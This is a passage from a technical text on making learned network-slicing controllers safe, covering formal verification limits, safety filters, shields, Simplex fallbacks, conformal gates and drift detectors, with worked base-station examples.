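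The diffRL properties also do not cover behavior over time, because each one compares single decisions. A controller can respond smoothly and in the right direction but always allocate slightly too little, so that a queue grows without limit. Proving that a queue stays bounded requires facts about arrivals and service as well as the network.

Suppose that at most 240 kilobits of emergency data arrive in any period, that each block carries at least 20 kilobits, and that a solver has proved that the network allocates at least 12 blocks whenever the queue exceeds 240 kilobits. A queue of 240 or less can reach at most 480 after the next arrivals. A queue between 240 and 480 loses at least 240 and gains at most 240, so it can't grow. A queue that starts at or below 480 therefore stays there after any number of decisions, as long as the assumptions hold.

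This argument requires a proof about only one decision, so there is no need to join thousands of copies of the network. But it assumes that the reported queue is current and exact. If a report can be 10 per cent too low, a true queue just above 240 kilobits may appear as 216, so the solver must prove the 12-block rule for every report from 216 kilobits up. If reports are two periods old, the argument must also include the allocations made since. And a bounded queue doesn't guarantee prompt service. With 200 kilobits waiting and no new arrivals, the network could allocate nothing for an hour without breaking the 480-kilobit limit. Having a classical rule take over, as described earlier, is another way to bound queues.

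The solvers left more queries undecided when the input ranges were wider. For Pensieve, they settled most queries when each input could vary over the middle 60 or 80 per cent of its range, but many fewer over the full range. For Aurora, they proved all three properties over the middle 70 per cent of each input's range and found counterexamples to all three over the full range. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so the proofs covered only about 4 per cent ($0.7^9 \approx 0.04$) of the volume of possible inputs.

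A region's share of the envelope's volume can differ from how often the system operates there, and the middle could contain most ordinary traffic. For a safety requirement, however, the edges deserve the most attention, because queues are full and channels are poor there. The CMARS jump occurred in a state with very low inputs, which a check of the middle of each range would probably have missed. An operator can divide the envelope into smaller regions and give the solvers more time on those that matter most. Any undecided region counts as unproved, even if the solvers settled 104 of its 105 queries.

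The proof also starts at the network's input, so it does not cover the estimator. If a fixed filter moves its estimate 36 per cent of the way towards each measurement, as in the earlier example with the sensor queue, a single error of 10 packets shifts the estimate by 3.6. A proof that the network tolerates errors of 3.6 packets would cover that case. But if every measurement is 10 packets too high, the estimate drifts until it is also 10 too high, and the proof no longer applies. A filter with fixed weights is a linear formula, so engineers could place it in front of the network and verify both together over several steps. An estimator that simulates thousands of possible queues is much harder to include, so engineers would have to measure its errors instead.

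Counterexamples can help repair a controller. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest using them as a sign that training should continue, adding them to the training data, or writing a rule that overrides the network in those conditions. Zangooei and colleagues also propose penalizing violations during training, or choosing a network design that is monotonic by construction. Such a design removes the need to prove monotonicity afterwards, but it could hurt performance if the best allocation doesn't always move in one direction.

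Retraining the network on the jump from 3 blocks to 29 might remove that jump but create another elsewhere, so the engineers have to run all the queries again on the new weights. An override leaves the network's weights and existing proofs unchanged, but the engineers then have to verify the network and the override as one controller.

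## Checking and correcting each action before it takes effect

A rule that overrides the network is one kind of safety filter, a component that blocks or alters a proposed action before it takes effect. A filter checks the network's output in every period, so it can stop a dangerous action that testers never encountered and solvers never ruled out. It can check R1, R2 and R6 (the 30-block total, the emergency minimum and the limit on jumps) using only the proposed allocation, the previous one and the latest report. To check R3, the limit on late emergency data, it has to predict the allocation's effect.

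### Masking forbidden actions

The simplest filter, a mask, removes forbidden actions from the network's choices. Suppose the base station's network gives a probability to each of the 496 ways to use all 30 blocks. When emergency callers have traffic, 171 of those allocations break R2. The mask sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest to total 100 per cent. If the forbidden allocations had a combined probability of 50 per cent and two permitted ones had 30 and 20 per cent, the permitted ones would rise to 60 and 40 per cent.

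Masking is harder when the controller builds an allocation in stages. CMARS, for example, serves the slices one at a time, so if video comes first, the mask has to limit it to 24 blocks before the other slices are served.

Engineers also need to check that the mask always allows at least one action. Without R6's exemption for emergency calls, for example, a slice with no blocks could gain only four when a call begins. R2 requires six, so the mask would forbid every allocation.

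### Projecting onto the allowed set

Projection replaces a forbidden proposal with the closest permitted one. For a proposal $a$, the filter solves

$$\min_{a'}\ \tfrac12\lVert a'-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a'_e+a'_v+a'_s\le 30,\quad a'_e\ge 6,\quad a'_v,a'_s\ge 0.$$

Suppose the network outputs a separate number for each slice and proposes (4, 20, 10) for emergency calls, video and sensors. The total is 34 blocks, four too many. Taking an equal share from each slice would leave the emergency slice with 2.67 blocks, well below its minimum, so the filter sets that slice to six. The network proposed 30 blocks for the other two slices, but only 24 remain. The filter takes three from each, which gives the closest allocation, (6, 17, 7). The sum of squared changes is 4 + 9 + 9 = 22, compared with 24 for the next-best choice, (6, 18, 6).

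Blocks come in whole numbers, so the exact answer may need rounding. For the proposal (4, 21, 10), the exact answer is (6, 17.5, 6.5), and rounding both halves up would allocate 31 blocks. The program therefore needs a fixed rule for ties and a final check of the total.

Equal cuts can also leave a small slice with nothing. A proposal of (4, 29, 1) becomes (6, 24, 0), and if the network keeps making the same proposal, the sensors never report. Engineers can give the smaller slice's changes more weight in the formula, or add a rule that reserves blocks for any sensor reading that has waited 50 seconds. The rule more directly protects R5, the one-minute limit on sensor readings.

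### Predicting the delay an allocation will cause

The projection above guarantees only six emergency blocks, even when the callers need twelve. To enforce a limit on delay, the filter needs a model that predicts the delay under each possible allocation. Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) built such a filter in *SafeSlice* for a simulated base station with video, voice and virtual-reality gaming slices. Their controller, like the one in the running example, chooses a new allocation every tenth of a second.

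Nagib and colleagues' model, a set of decision trees, predicts a slice's average delay from each slice's share of recent traffic, the proposed allocation and the last measured delay. If any slice's predicted delay exceeds its limit, the filter finds all the allocations predicted to keep every delay within its limit and picks the one closest to the proposal, so that the replacement uses about as much capacity as the original. Their published algorithm has no step for when no allocation passes, so an engineer who adopted it would have to add one.

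The tests of SafeSlice's filter used familiar and new traffic, each with the gaming slice's delay limit either unchanged at 10 milliseconds or tightened to 5. SafeSlice's largest reductions relative to any other method were 83 per cent in average delay, 93 per cent in breaches of the delay limit and 22 per cent in resource use. The saving in resources can't be relative to the same controller without the filter, because that controller used the least capacity of all. The unfiltered controller also broke the long-run delay limit in all four kinds of test, although its reward included a penalty for delay. This is good evidence that a penalty during training can't replace a check during service.

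The prediction model had a typical error of 4.42 milliseconds. If errors were Gaussian and equally large at all delays, 95 per cent confidence in meeting the 10-millisecond limit would require a predicted delay below 2.7 milliseconds. For the 5-millisecond limit, the predicted delay would have to be negative. SafeSlice adds no such margin. It did worse when the limit was tighter, and Nagib and colleagues think prediction error may be the reason. They also report that a perfect predictor would have improved the results only slightly, so the errors were probably smaller near the limits than overall. All the tests were simulations, and the model predicts a slice's average delay, not each user's.

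### Looking several steps ahead

An allocation can be harmless in the current period and still make a later failure unavoidable. Suppose 900 kilobits of emergency data have two periods left before their deadline, and the channel is so poor that all 30 blocks together carry only 600 kilobits per period. If the network allocates six blocks now, it delivers 120 kilobits and leaves 780, so some data will miss the deadline even if the next period uses every block. The filter has to require at least 15 blocks now, so that no more than 600 kilobits remain.

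A filter that checks each action before it takes effect is often called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that relies on a backup controller and an invariant set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. Before each decision, the shield simulates the learned controller's action for one step and then the backup controller for up to $N$ steps. If the simulated system stays safe throughout and reaches the invariant set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

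The proof works by induction. A permitted action always leaves a way back to safety, and the backup controller follows that way back if the next proposal fails the check. Engineers can therefore treat the network as a black box and need to verify only the backup controller, which can be a simple linear formula.

Because the future is uncertain, each check has some probability $\epsilon_t$ of being wrong. The probability of any failure over a whole run is at most the sum of these probabilities. As in the earlier calculation for R3, each check can be wrong at most once in 60 million times. With Gaussian errors, that requires a margin of about 5.5 standard deviations. Goodall and Belardinelli learn the system's behaviour from data and approximate its future states as Gaussian. That may work well for a moving machine, but a Gaussian tail underestimates the probability of events like a surge of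 emergency calls.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design applies the same idea to whole controllers. It combines a high-performance controller (here, the learned one), a simple verified controller and a decision module that chooses between them. The learned controller runs as long as the system is in a state from which the verified controller could bring it back to safety. When the system reaches the edge of that set of states, the decision module switches to the verified controller until the system has recovered.

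If engineers make the region too large, the switch can come too late to prevent a failure. If they make it too small, the verified controller takes over unnecessarily, and the operator loses much of the benefit of the learned one. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate the region in two stages before deployment. They first find a core where the verified controller always converges, then add surrounding states from which it is certain to reach the core. They do this separately for different operating conditions, so the decision module can use a larger region when conditions are easy.

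They tested this on a path-following robot, first in simulation and then on hardware, and report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between the robot's decisions. Repeating the calculation for a base station would require firm limits on how fast calls can arrive, which are harder to establish than the equations of a wheeled robot.

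Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex to filters that solve an optimisation problem in every period. Those filters can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, and may not finish the calculation in time. Another alternative is to blend the two controllers' actions, which avoids sudden switches but is difficult to verify. If the learned controller proposes (6, 20, 4) and the verified one proposes (18, 6, 6), an equal blend is (12, 13, 5), which fails if the emergency callers need 18 blocks.

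In Zheng and colleagues' framework, the known failure modes and the thresholds for switching come from earlier testing, and the monitors and constraints come from verification.

### A stable rule above a queue threshold

For queues, the boundary can simply be a queue length. *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) uses a learned policy while queues are short and a known stable rule once they pass a threshold $U$. We can see why this works by using a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system has strayed from where it should be. If its value falls on average whenever it is large, the system can't drift away forever.

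Take a single queue of length $Q_t$ and let $D_t=\max(0,Q_t-U)$ be its excess over the threshold. Suppose the queue never changes by more than $W$ in one period and the stable rule shrinks it by at least $\epsilon$ on average whenever it is at or above $U$. With $D_t^2$ as the Lyapunov function,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{t+1}^2-D_t^2\mid Q_t\right]\le W^2-2\epsilon D_t.$$

Below the threshold, the excess is zero, and even the worst decision can raise it to at most $W$. Above the threshold, the stable rule pulls it down. When the inequality is added up over a long run, the terms on the left cancel except for the first and last. The average excess is therefore at most $W^2/(2\epsilon)$, which gives

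$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[Q_t]\le U+\frac{W^2}{2\epsilon}.$$

For the video slice, let $U$ be 20 megabits, $W$ be 1.8 megabits and $\epsilon$ be 0.1. The average queue is then at most 36.2 megabits, however badly the network was trained, because the bound does not depend on the network's decisions. If reports can be 10 per cent too low, the stable rule may not take over until the true queue reaches 22.2 megabits, and the bound rises to 38.4 megabits. Even with this bound, a poor network could keep the queue near 20 megabits all day.

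Liu and colleagues also prove a result about performance. Their policy learns the system's transition probabilities and calculates the best decisions for a copy of the system in which each queue can hold at most $U$ jobs. If $\rho^*$ is the lowest possible average backlog, theirs approaches at most

$$\rho^*+O\!\left(\frac{\text{poly}(U)}{e^{U}}\right),$$

where $\text{poly}(U)$ is a polynomial in $U$. The chance of long queues falls exponentially as $U$ grows, while the cost of each trip above the threshold grows only polynomially.

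This proof needs four assumptions. The stable rule must shorten long queues, and so must the best policy for the limited copy. That copy must be able to get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. Small errors in the learned probabilities must not change which policy is best. The result covers the average within each learning episode as the episodes get longer. Liu and colleagues only conjecture that it also holds for the average over all time.

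In a simulation of two queues sharing one server, the stable rule always served the longer queue. The average backlog was 2.38 jobs with a threshold of 5, and 2.24 with a threshold of 10 or 20. A threshold of 8 cut the backlog by 23 per cent compared with the stable rule alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from decisions about short queues, where mistakes also do the least harm. But the method explores by taking random actions below the threshold, so an operator would have to train it in a simulator.

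### Logging, training and testing with the filter in place

The operator should log both the proposed and the executed action. Suppose the network proposes (4, 20, 10), the filter changes it to (6, 17, 7) and the emergency slice delivers 360 kilobits over a clear channel. If the log contained only the proposal, those 360 kilobits would appear to come from four blocks, or 90 kilobits per block, when a block can carry only 60. A simulator or controller trained on that log would underestimate how many blocks emergency calls need.

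A log of only the executed allocations would show the right number of blocks but not the filter's corrections. If the filter changed 1 per cent of proposals last month and 20 per cent this month, the traffic or the network's inputs have probably changed, even though every executed allocation still looks normal. The log should therefore record each proposal, the executed allocation and the rule that caused any correction.

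Engineers should train the controller with the filter in place, because every correction leads to queues that the network's own choice would not have produced. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) measured how much a controller can come to depend on its filter, which they call a shield. They trained controllers on six grid puzzles, such as reaching an exit without hitting a moving robot. Some controllers had a shield throughout, some never had one, and some lost it after 1,000 training episodes. The table gives the average number of violations across 5,000 episodes, with at most one per episode.

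| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The controllers that suddenly lost their shield had learned some safe habits but had also relied on it to block bad actions. Removing the shield gradually worked much better but still didn't eliminate violations. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield only where it is too cautious and a violation would not be critical, which rules out removing it for emergency calls.

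The shield also sped up learning. In one maze, a controller that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so training included many more successful episodes.

A filter can also mask the controller's mistakes during training. If the filter turns both (4, 20, 10) and (5, 20, 9) into legal allocations without a penalty, training does little to discourage either proposal. A small penalty for each correction helps discourage both. The final test campaign must use the same filter as the live station, and engineers can run separate simulations without it to find out how much the controller depends on it.

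### When the filter has only estimates

Everything so far assumes that the filter knows the state, but it usually has the same late and noisy reports as the controller. Carr and colleagues deal with this by tracking every state that could be the true one. Let $B$ be that set. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new set is

$$B'=\{s' : P(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } O(o\mid s')>0\}.$$

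The shield permits an action only if the controller can still avoid failure from every set $B'$ that could follow. Since $B$ depends only on what is possible, engineers don't need to know any probabilities. To guarantee that the controller avoids bad states, the model must include every transition that can really happen, and it may also include some that can't. One explanatory sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the theorem is correct.

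To guarantee that 240 kilobits of emergency data are sent in one period, the base station's shield must require twelve blocks, the number needed on a poor channel. This holds even if the estimator gives a 99 per cent probability that the channel is clear. Whenever the channel is clear, eight of the twelve blocks go unused, though they could have carried up to 480 kilobits of video.

Carr and colleagues found a similar problem in a puzzle called Evade, where the shield blocked moves with only a tiny chance of a collision. The shield barely improved the controller's reward, and they note that shielding could in principle reduce the reward. The controller could sometimes avoid the restriction by scanning the grid to rule out some of the other robot's possible positions. A base station could likewise request a fresh channel report before giving blocks back to video.

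With Gaussian noise, no state is impossible, so a shield that covered every state might block every action. Engineers then have to ignore states whose probability is below a small threshold, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. The Carr study is also limited to small, finite problems. Evade has 4,232 states, while the base station's three queues can have billions of combinations. Engineers would need to group queue lengths into ranges and prove that the shield is safe for every length in each range.

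### OpenTwin: predicting an action's outcome with a digital twin

Zhang and colleagues built OpenTwin, a digital twin for Open RAN, where an operator may install one company's control program on base stations from several others. Nobody can then check the whole chain, and even the acknowledgement of a command can be wrong. In the release they tested of OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G system, every control handler reported success without calling the scheduler, the software that assigns the blocks. In another case, the same acknowledgement byte had different meanings in two versions of the control protocol, so a command could take effect while the sender was told that it had not.

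These faults show that a log should include the allocation in force as well as the proposed and commanded ones. They occurred in particular software releases, so they aren't evidence that base stations in general ignore commands. When Zhang and colleagues connected a second system, srsRAN, they checked its scheduler directly and found that it assigned exactly the commanded number of blocks.

OpenTwin first infers simulator settings, such as bandwidth and packet size, from the network's measurements, using models trained on 300 simulated runs with known settings. It then simulates several candidate configurations and keeps the one whose output best matches the real measurements. In tests, this step reduced the average mismatch from 18.9 to 10.3 per cent. But only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved closer to their true values. The others moved further away, which is the identifiability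 problem described earlier.

Because the settings may be wrong, OpenTwin uses two adaptive filters to correct the simulator's output towards each new measurement while the network runs. Across seven network sizes, the filters reduced the median error from 14.4–34.9 per cent to 2.7–6.5 per cent. A separate drift detector, based on a statistical method called an e-process, restarts the inference when the twin no longer matches the network.

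The main test used a program that saves energy by switching off cells. Simulating eight seconds of network time takes about two minutes, far too slow to check each action, so OpenTwin uses a short formula instead. If a cell is already empty, the formula predicts that switching it off changes nothing. Otherwise, it assumes that the cell's traffic moves to the least busy neighbour, increases that traffic to allow for less efficient transmission, and lowers the moved users' predicted signal quality by a fixed amount. The check takes about 7.5 microseconds.

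### The conformal gate

A formula this simple will often be wrong, so OpenTwin adds a margin using conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a range for the next outcome. In the method's basic form, an engineer collects, say, 19 past errors and uses the 18th smallest as the radius of the range. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, so it falls within the radius at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds for any distribution and any prediction formula, but a bad formula produces a wide range.

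Network conditions change, so OpenTwin adjusts the radius $q$ after every decision:

$$q'=\max\{0,\ q+\gamma(\text{err}-\alpha)\}.$$

Here err is 1 if the real outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, $\alpha$ is the operator's error budget, and $\gamma$ sets the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 1 percentage point, each miss widens the radius by 0.9 points and each success narrows it by 0.1, so one miss and nine successes leave it unchanged.

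The gate admits an action only if the entire range lies within the safe region. In the energy tests, the safe region required a cell load of at most 50 per cent and a minimum signal quality. Suppose load is the only measurement and the radius is 11 per cent of the predicted value. If the formula predicts a load of 44 per cent, the range extends up to 48.8 per cent and the gate admits the action, but at a predicted load of 46 per cent the range extends up to 51.1 per cent and the gate rejects it.

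The proof of the guarantee is short. Each update raises $q$ by at least $\gamma(\text{err}-\alpha)$, since the floor at zero can only push it higher. If no error score can exceed $B$, then $q$ can't exceed $B+\gamma$, because a radius above $B$ never misses. Adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t\le\alpha+\frac{B+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The gate admits an action only when the whole range is safe, so if the outcome is unsafe, it fell outside the range. Every such false approval is therefore a miss, and the long-run rate of false approvals can't exceed $\alpha$ either. The second term can take a long time to fade. With $B$ at 50 percentage points and $\gamma$ at 0.5, it takes about 10,000 decisions to fall to 0.01.

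Zhang and colleagues found that the false approval rate was at most a tenth of the budget for every budget from 0.05 to 0.30. In the worst drifting scenario with a budget of 0.05, the rate was 0.0016. A program that could act without the gate broke the safety limits in 34.6 per cent of steps under stable conditions and 11.1 per cent under drift. In short runs with changing conditions, the ranges contained the outcome about 84 to 85 per cent of the time instead of the intended 90, because 27 to 35 decisions were too few for the radius to adapt.

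With a budget of 0.30, the gate allowed only 47 per cent of the safe actions, so it kept only about 40 per cent of the energy saving that perfect foresight would have achieved. In tests on radio hardware that weakened the signal in steps, the gate allowed every step up to 30 decibels and blocked those at 35 and 40. When Zhang and colleagues ran the blocked steps anyway, the data rate fell below the minimum at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35.

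### What the error budget covers

The guarantee limits false approvals as a share of all decision steps, including those where the gate admitted no action. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the gate admits an action in 10 per cent of steps. In 1,000 steps, it admits 100 actions, and 50 of them, or half, could be unsafe without exceeding the budget.

This could happen if the effects of doing nothing were much easier to predict than those of acting. The successes on refused steps would keep the radius small, and most of the misses would fall on admitted actions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, at least 69.6 per cent of misses instead fell on refused steps. Even so, with the 0.30 budget, 92.3 per cent of admitted actions were safe, so about one in 13 was not. That rate is more useful to an operator than the rate over all steps.

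One remedy is to update the radius only after admitted actions. The same proof then limits the unsafe share of admitted actions to $\alpha$, plus a term that shrinks as the number of admissions grows. If the gate admits one action in ten, that term takes ten times as many steps to shrink as it would if the gate admitted every action. The gate could also get stuck. If the radius grows until the gate blocks every action, no new results arrive to reduce the radius. The operator would then need to run supervised trial actions to restart the gate.

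A limit on the long-run rate also allows failures to cluster. At 5%, a month's false approvals could add up to a day and a half, all during one motorway pile-up. The budgets are also far too high for R3, since a rate of 0.05 allows 300 false approvals in every ten-minute episode. A budget small enough for R3 would need a very long record of past errors, because $n$ calibration results can't support a budget below $1/(n+1)$. With the 39 results in Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, the smallest possible budget was 0.025.

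Refusing an action is also riskier at the base station than in the energy tests, where a refusal left the cells as they were, which was usually acceptable. A slice allocator that keeps its previous allocation during a surge may leave emergency callers with six blocks when they need twelve. Each refusal therefore has to trigger an allocation that engineers have checked separately for the conditions in which the gate is likely to refuse.

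## Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions and switching to a fallback

When a filter or gate rejects one allocation, the station needs a substitute allocation for only a tenth of a second. If rejections continue, or the traffic no longer resembles anything in the training data, the learned controller may no longer be fit to run the station. A monitor checks for these signs during service and, when it finds them, switches control to a fallback, a simpler controller that engineers already trust.

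*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes that the system keep calculating how likely it is that the assumptions behind earlier proofs and tests still hold.

### What to monitor

| Signal | What a change may mean | Warning before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as traffic and channel reports | Conditions differ from those in training | Often, though many unusual inputs are harmless |
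| Estimator residuals (measurements minus predictions) | A faulty sensor, a command that never took effect or a new traffic pattern | Often |
| Simulator prediction error | The test results no longer describe this station | Usually, if the change is gradual |
| Disagreement among separately trained controllers | Training did not settle what to do here | Sometimes, but the copies can share a mistake |
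| Filter interventions | The network is proposing allocations that break a rule | Yes, for the rules that the filter enforces |
| Outcomes, such as emergency waits | A requirement is failing or close to failing | Only for near misses |

Outcomes are the most relevant signal, but they are the slowest to show a problem. A controller that only just meets R3, the limit on late emergency data, fails about once in 69 days. Even if its failure rate rose tenfold, failures would still be about a week apart. The operator can instead count near misses, such as emergency waits over 200 milliseconds, which happen more often.

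Outcomes can be bad even when the controller makes no mistake. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) presents ReGuard, a system that looks for regret, the gap between a controller's performance and the best achievable in the same conditions. When emergency callers send more data than all 30 blocks can carry, they get poor service but regret is low, so switching controllers won't help.

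Filter interventions are easy to count, but a controller can have a low count simply because it does little. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested language models that manage a load balancer, with guardrails that corrected illegal plans. The guardrails fired on 1.63 per cent of all decisions and on 5.2 per cent of decisions by the model that triggered them most. They never fired for the best models or for a small model that the study describes as inert.

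### The online safety assurance problem

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, named this task the online safety assurance problem, which is to decide in real time, from the observations so far, whether a learned controller's next decision is reliable. They studied it with Pensieve, the video controller, and used a simple buffer-based rule like BBA as the fallback. They compared three signals.

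| Signal | How it works | Training time | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs | A classifier learns the region that contains most of the training data and flags recent network speeds outside it | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms |
| Disagreement among policies | Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting weights, each give probabilities for the next bitrate | About 8 hours per copy | 3 ms |
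| Disagreement among value estimates | Five networks each predict the future reward of the same Pensieve policy | About 4 hours per network | 4 ms |

The novelty classifier receives the average and standard deviation of the last ten network speeds, for each of the last five steps (30 steps for artificial data). If it flags three steps in a row, the fallback takes over. For the other two signals, the program drops the two outputs furthest from the average and measures how much the remaining three disagree. It switches to the fallback when the *variance* of that disagreement over five steps stays above a threshold for a set number of steps. Read literally, this rule would miss copies whose outputs disagree by a large but steady amount, so an engineer who adopts it should also check the level of disagreement.

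Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network conditions, two from mobile recordings and four artificial. When Pensieve ran on the same kind of data it had trained on, it beat the buffer rule in all six. The three safeguarded versions also beat the buffer rule but did worse than Pensieve alone, since false alarms sometimes switched them from Pensieve to the buffer rule. Rotman and colleagues had set the thresholds so that this loss was the same for all three versions.

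They then tested all 30 combinations in which the training and test conditions differed. Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule, and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. Each safeguard improved Pensieve's worst, average and median scores, but the average was still worse than random choice when policy disagreement was the signal.

Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good policies. At the base station, for example, one copy might choose (6, 18, 6) and another (7, 16, 7), and neither choice would do harm. Such copies disagree even in familiar conditions, so a monitor with a threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms misses real changes. Value estimates avoid this problem because they are all estimates for the same policy.

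Novelty detection gave the best worst-case and average scores. Value disagreement gave the highest single score, because it can keep using Pensieve when conditions are new but Pensieve still performs well. The worst case matters more for emergency calls, which favours novelty detection.

The study is good evidence that switching can limit the damage from a mismatch, but weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be in real use. Of the 30 mismatched combinations, 28 involve at least one artificial dataset, in which each network speed is independent of the last. The scores also measure overall viewing quality, not the frequency of rare failures.

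### Guardrails in operating systems and networks

Operating systems face the same problem when they divide processors, memory and disk access among programs. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers write each guardrail as a property, a time to check it and an action to take if it fails. Properties can concern inputs, such as whether the workload resembles the training data; outputs, such as whether decisions are legal; or behaviour, such as whether the model beats a simple rule and saves more time than it takes to run. The possible actions are to log the violation, replace the model with an older rule, retrain it offline, or give some tasks lower priority or stop them.

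One guardrail monitors LinnOS, which predicts whether a disk request will be slow so that the system can send it to another copy of the data. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often the model has sent requests to a slow disk by mistake, and turns the model off if the rate exceeds 5 per cent. In the demonstration, average delay fell after the guardrail turned the model off. This is a single example, and the guardrail acted only after many requests had already been slow. The published rule also has no condition for turning the model back on.

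SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article about the wider project to build an operating system around learned policies, describes monitors that would prompt offline retraining when a policy stops meeting programs' needs. These monitors are still a research direction, and the complete operating system is still a goal.

Two systems for video over Starlink satellite links correct individual decisions instead of replacing the whole controller. In *SafeSABR* (2026), an "auditor" lowers any requested bitrate that could drain the playback buffer, and the share of requests it changes shows how often the controller needs correcting. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) compares a fixed auditor with one that also accounts for risky conditions, such as a low buffer. The second usually left the fewest sessions with severe stalls, but it intervened more often and sometimes reduced overall quality. Adding an auditor to the Pensieve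 controller reduced severe stalls and improved overall quality, because avoiding long stalls outweighed the loss in picture quality.

### False alarms at ten decisions a second

The base station makes 864,000 decisions a day. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises 8,640 false alarms a day, or one every ten seconds. If each alarm switches control to the fallback for ten seconds, the learned controller runs only about half the time.

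Suppose the monitor instead requires three flags in a row, as the novelty detector did. If errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is $0.01^3$, or one in a million, which gives about 0.9 false alarms a day. But errors are rarely independent, since one burst of traffic or one bad sensor can affect several readings. If half of all false flags are followed by another, the monitor raises about 1,080 false alarms a day.

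The rule also delays every true alarm by at least 200 milliseconds after the first flag, and by longer if a fault raises a flag on only some readings. When each reading has a 50 per cent chance of being flagged, the first flag takes two periods on average, and three in a row take 14.

### Detecting drift by accumulating evidence

A statistical test designed to be run once raises too many false alarms when a monitor repeats it after every measurement, because each repeat gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this while testing the drift detector in OpenTwin, their digital twin. They set an ordinary test to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and ran it on 5,000 samples with no drift. It raised a false alarm 4.8 per cent of the time when run once at the end, and 51.2 per cent of the time when run after every sample.

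The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated looks. It keeps a running score,

$$S_n=\max(0,\,S_{n-1})+\log\frac{p_1(X_n)}{p_0(X_n)},$$

where $X_n$ is the latest measurement, $p_0$ is its probability density in normal conditions and $p_1$ is its density after a change. Measurements that fit the changed conditions better raise the score, and the maximum prevents a long quiet period from building up credit against a later alarm.

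Let $z_n$ be the error in predicted emergency traffic, in standard deviations from its normal average. If the errors are Gaussian and the change would raise their average by $\delta$ standard deviations, each reading adds $\delta z_n-\delta^2/2$ to the score. With $\delta=1$, readings of 1.6, 1.1 and 2.0 add 1.1, 0.6 and 1.5, which raises the score from 0 to 3.2. None of the three readings exceeds 2.33, the level that a normal reading exceeds 1 per cent of the time.

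*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) measures false alarms by the average run length, which is the average number of steps before an alarm when nothing has changed. Raising the alarm when the score reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$ makes this average at least $1/\alpha$. For at most one false alarm a day on average, $1/\alpha$ is 864,000 and the threshold is about 13.7. The table compares this with the three-in-a-row rule, which has a similar false-alarm rate if readings are independent.

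| Rise in the average error | Three readings in a row above 2.33 | CUSUM with $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | About 140 seconds | About 3 seconds |
| 3 standard deviations | About half a second | About half a second |

CUSUM detects small changes much faster because it uses every reading, including those below the threshold. But even half a second is longer than the 300 milliseconds R3 allows, so the controller and its filter have to handle a sudden surge without relying on this kind of monitor, which is better suited to slower changes.

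An e-process is another way to accumulate evidence without fixing the number of looks in advance. One way to picture it is as the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets that conditions have changed. If nothing has changed and the odds are fair or worse, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ units is at most $\alpha$, however often anyone checks. Zhang and colleagues use

$$E_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{r=\nu_0+1}^{t}\exp\left(\delta_k z_r-\frac{\delta_k^2}{2}\right),$$

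where $\nu_0$ is the time of the last reset, $z_r$ is the standardised mismatch between the twin and the network, the $\delta_k$ are possible sizes of the change, and the weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1. Including several sizes means that nobody has to guess the right one. The alarm comes when $E_t\ge 1/\alpha$, so at $\alpha=0.001$ it comes when the starting unit has grown to 1,000. In the test with 5,000 samples and a 5 per cent budget, this detector raised a false alarm in only 2.3 per cent of runs when it checked every sample.

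The guarantee needs a condition on normal readings. Given everything observed so far, the next $z$ must have an average of zero or less, and large upward errors must be no more likely than a Gaussian bound allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\xi z_t}\mid\text{past}\right]\le e^{\xi^2/2}\qquad\text{for all }\xi\ge 0.$$

Readings don't have to be independent, but a common kind of dependence still violates this condition. If a positive error makes another likely, as when the forecast misses a busy hour, the next reading's expected value is above zero and the guarantee fails. The estimated standard deviation also has to be right. For Gaussian errors and $\delta=1$, if the true standard deviation is 20 per cent higher than the estimate, each factor averages 1.25 instead of 1. Engineers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on recordings from normal weeks that they did not use to set up the detector.

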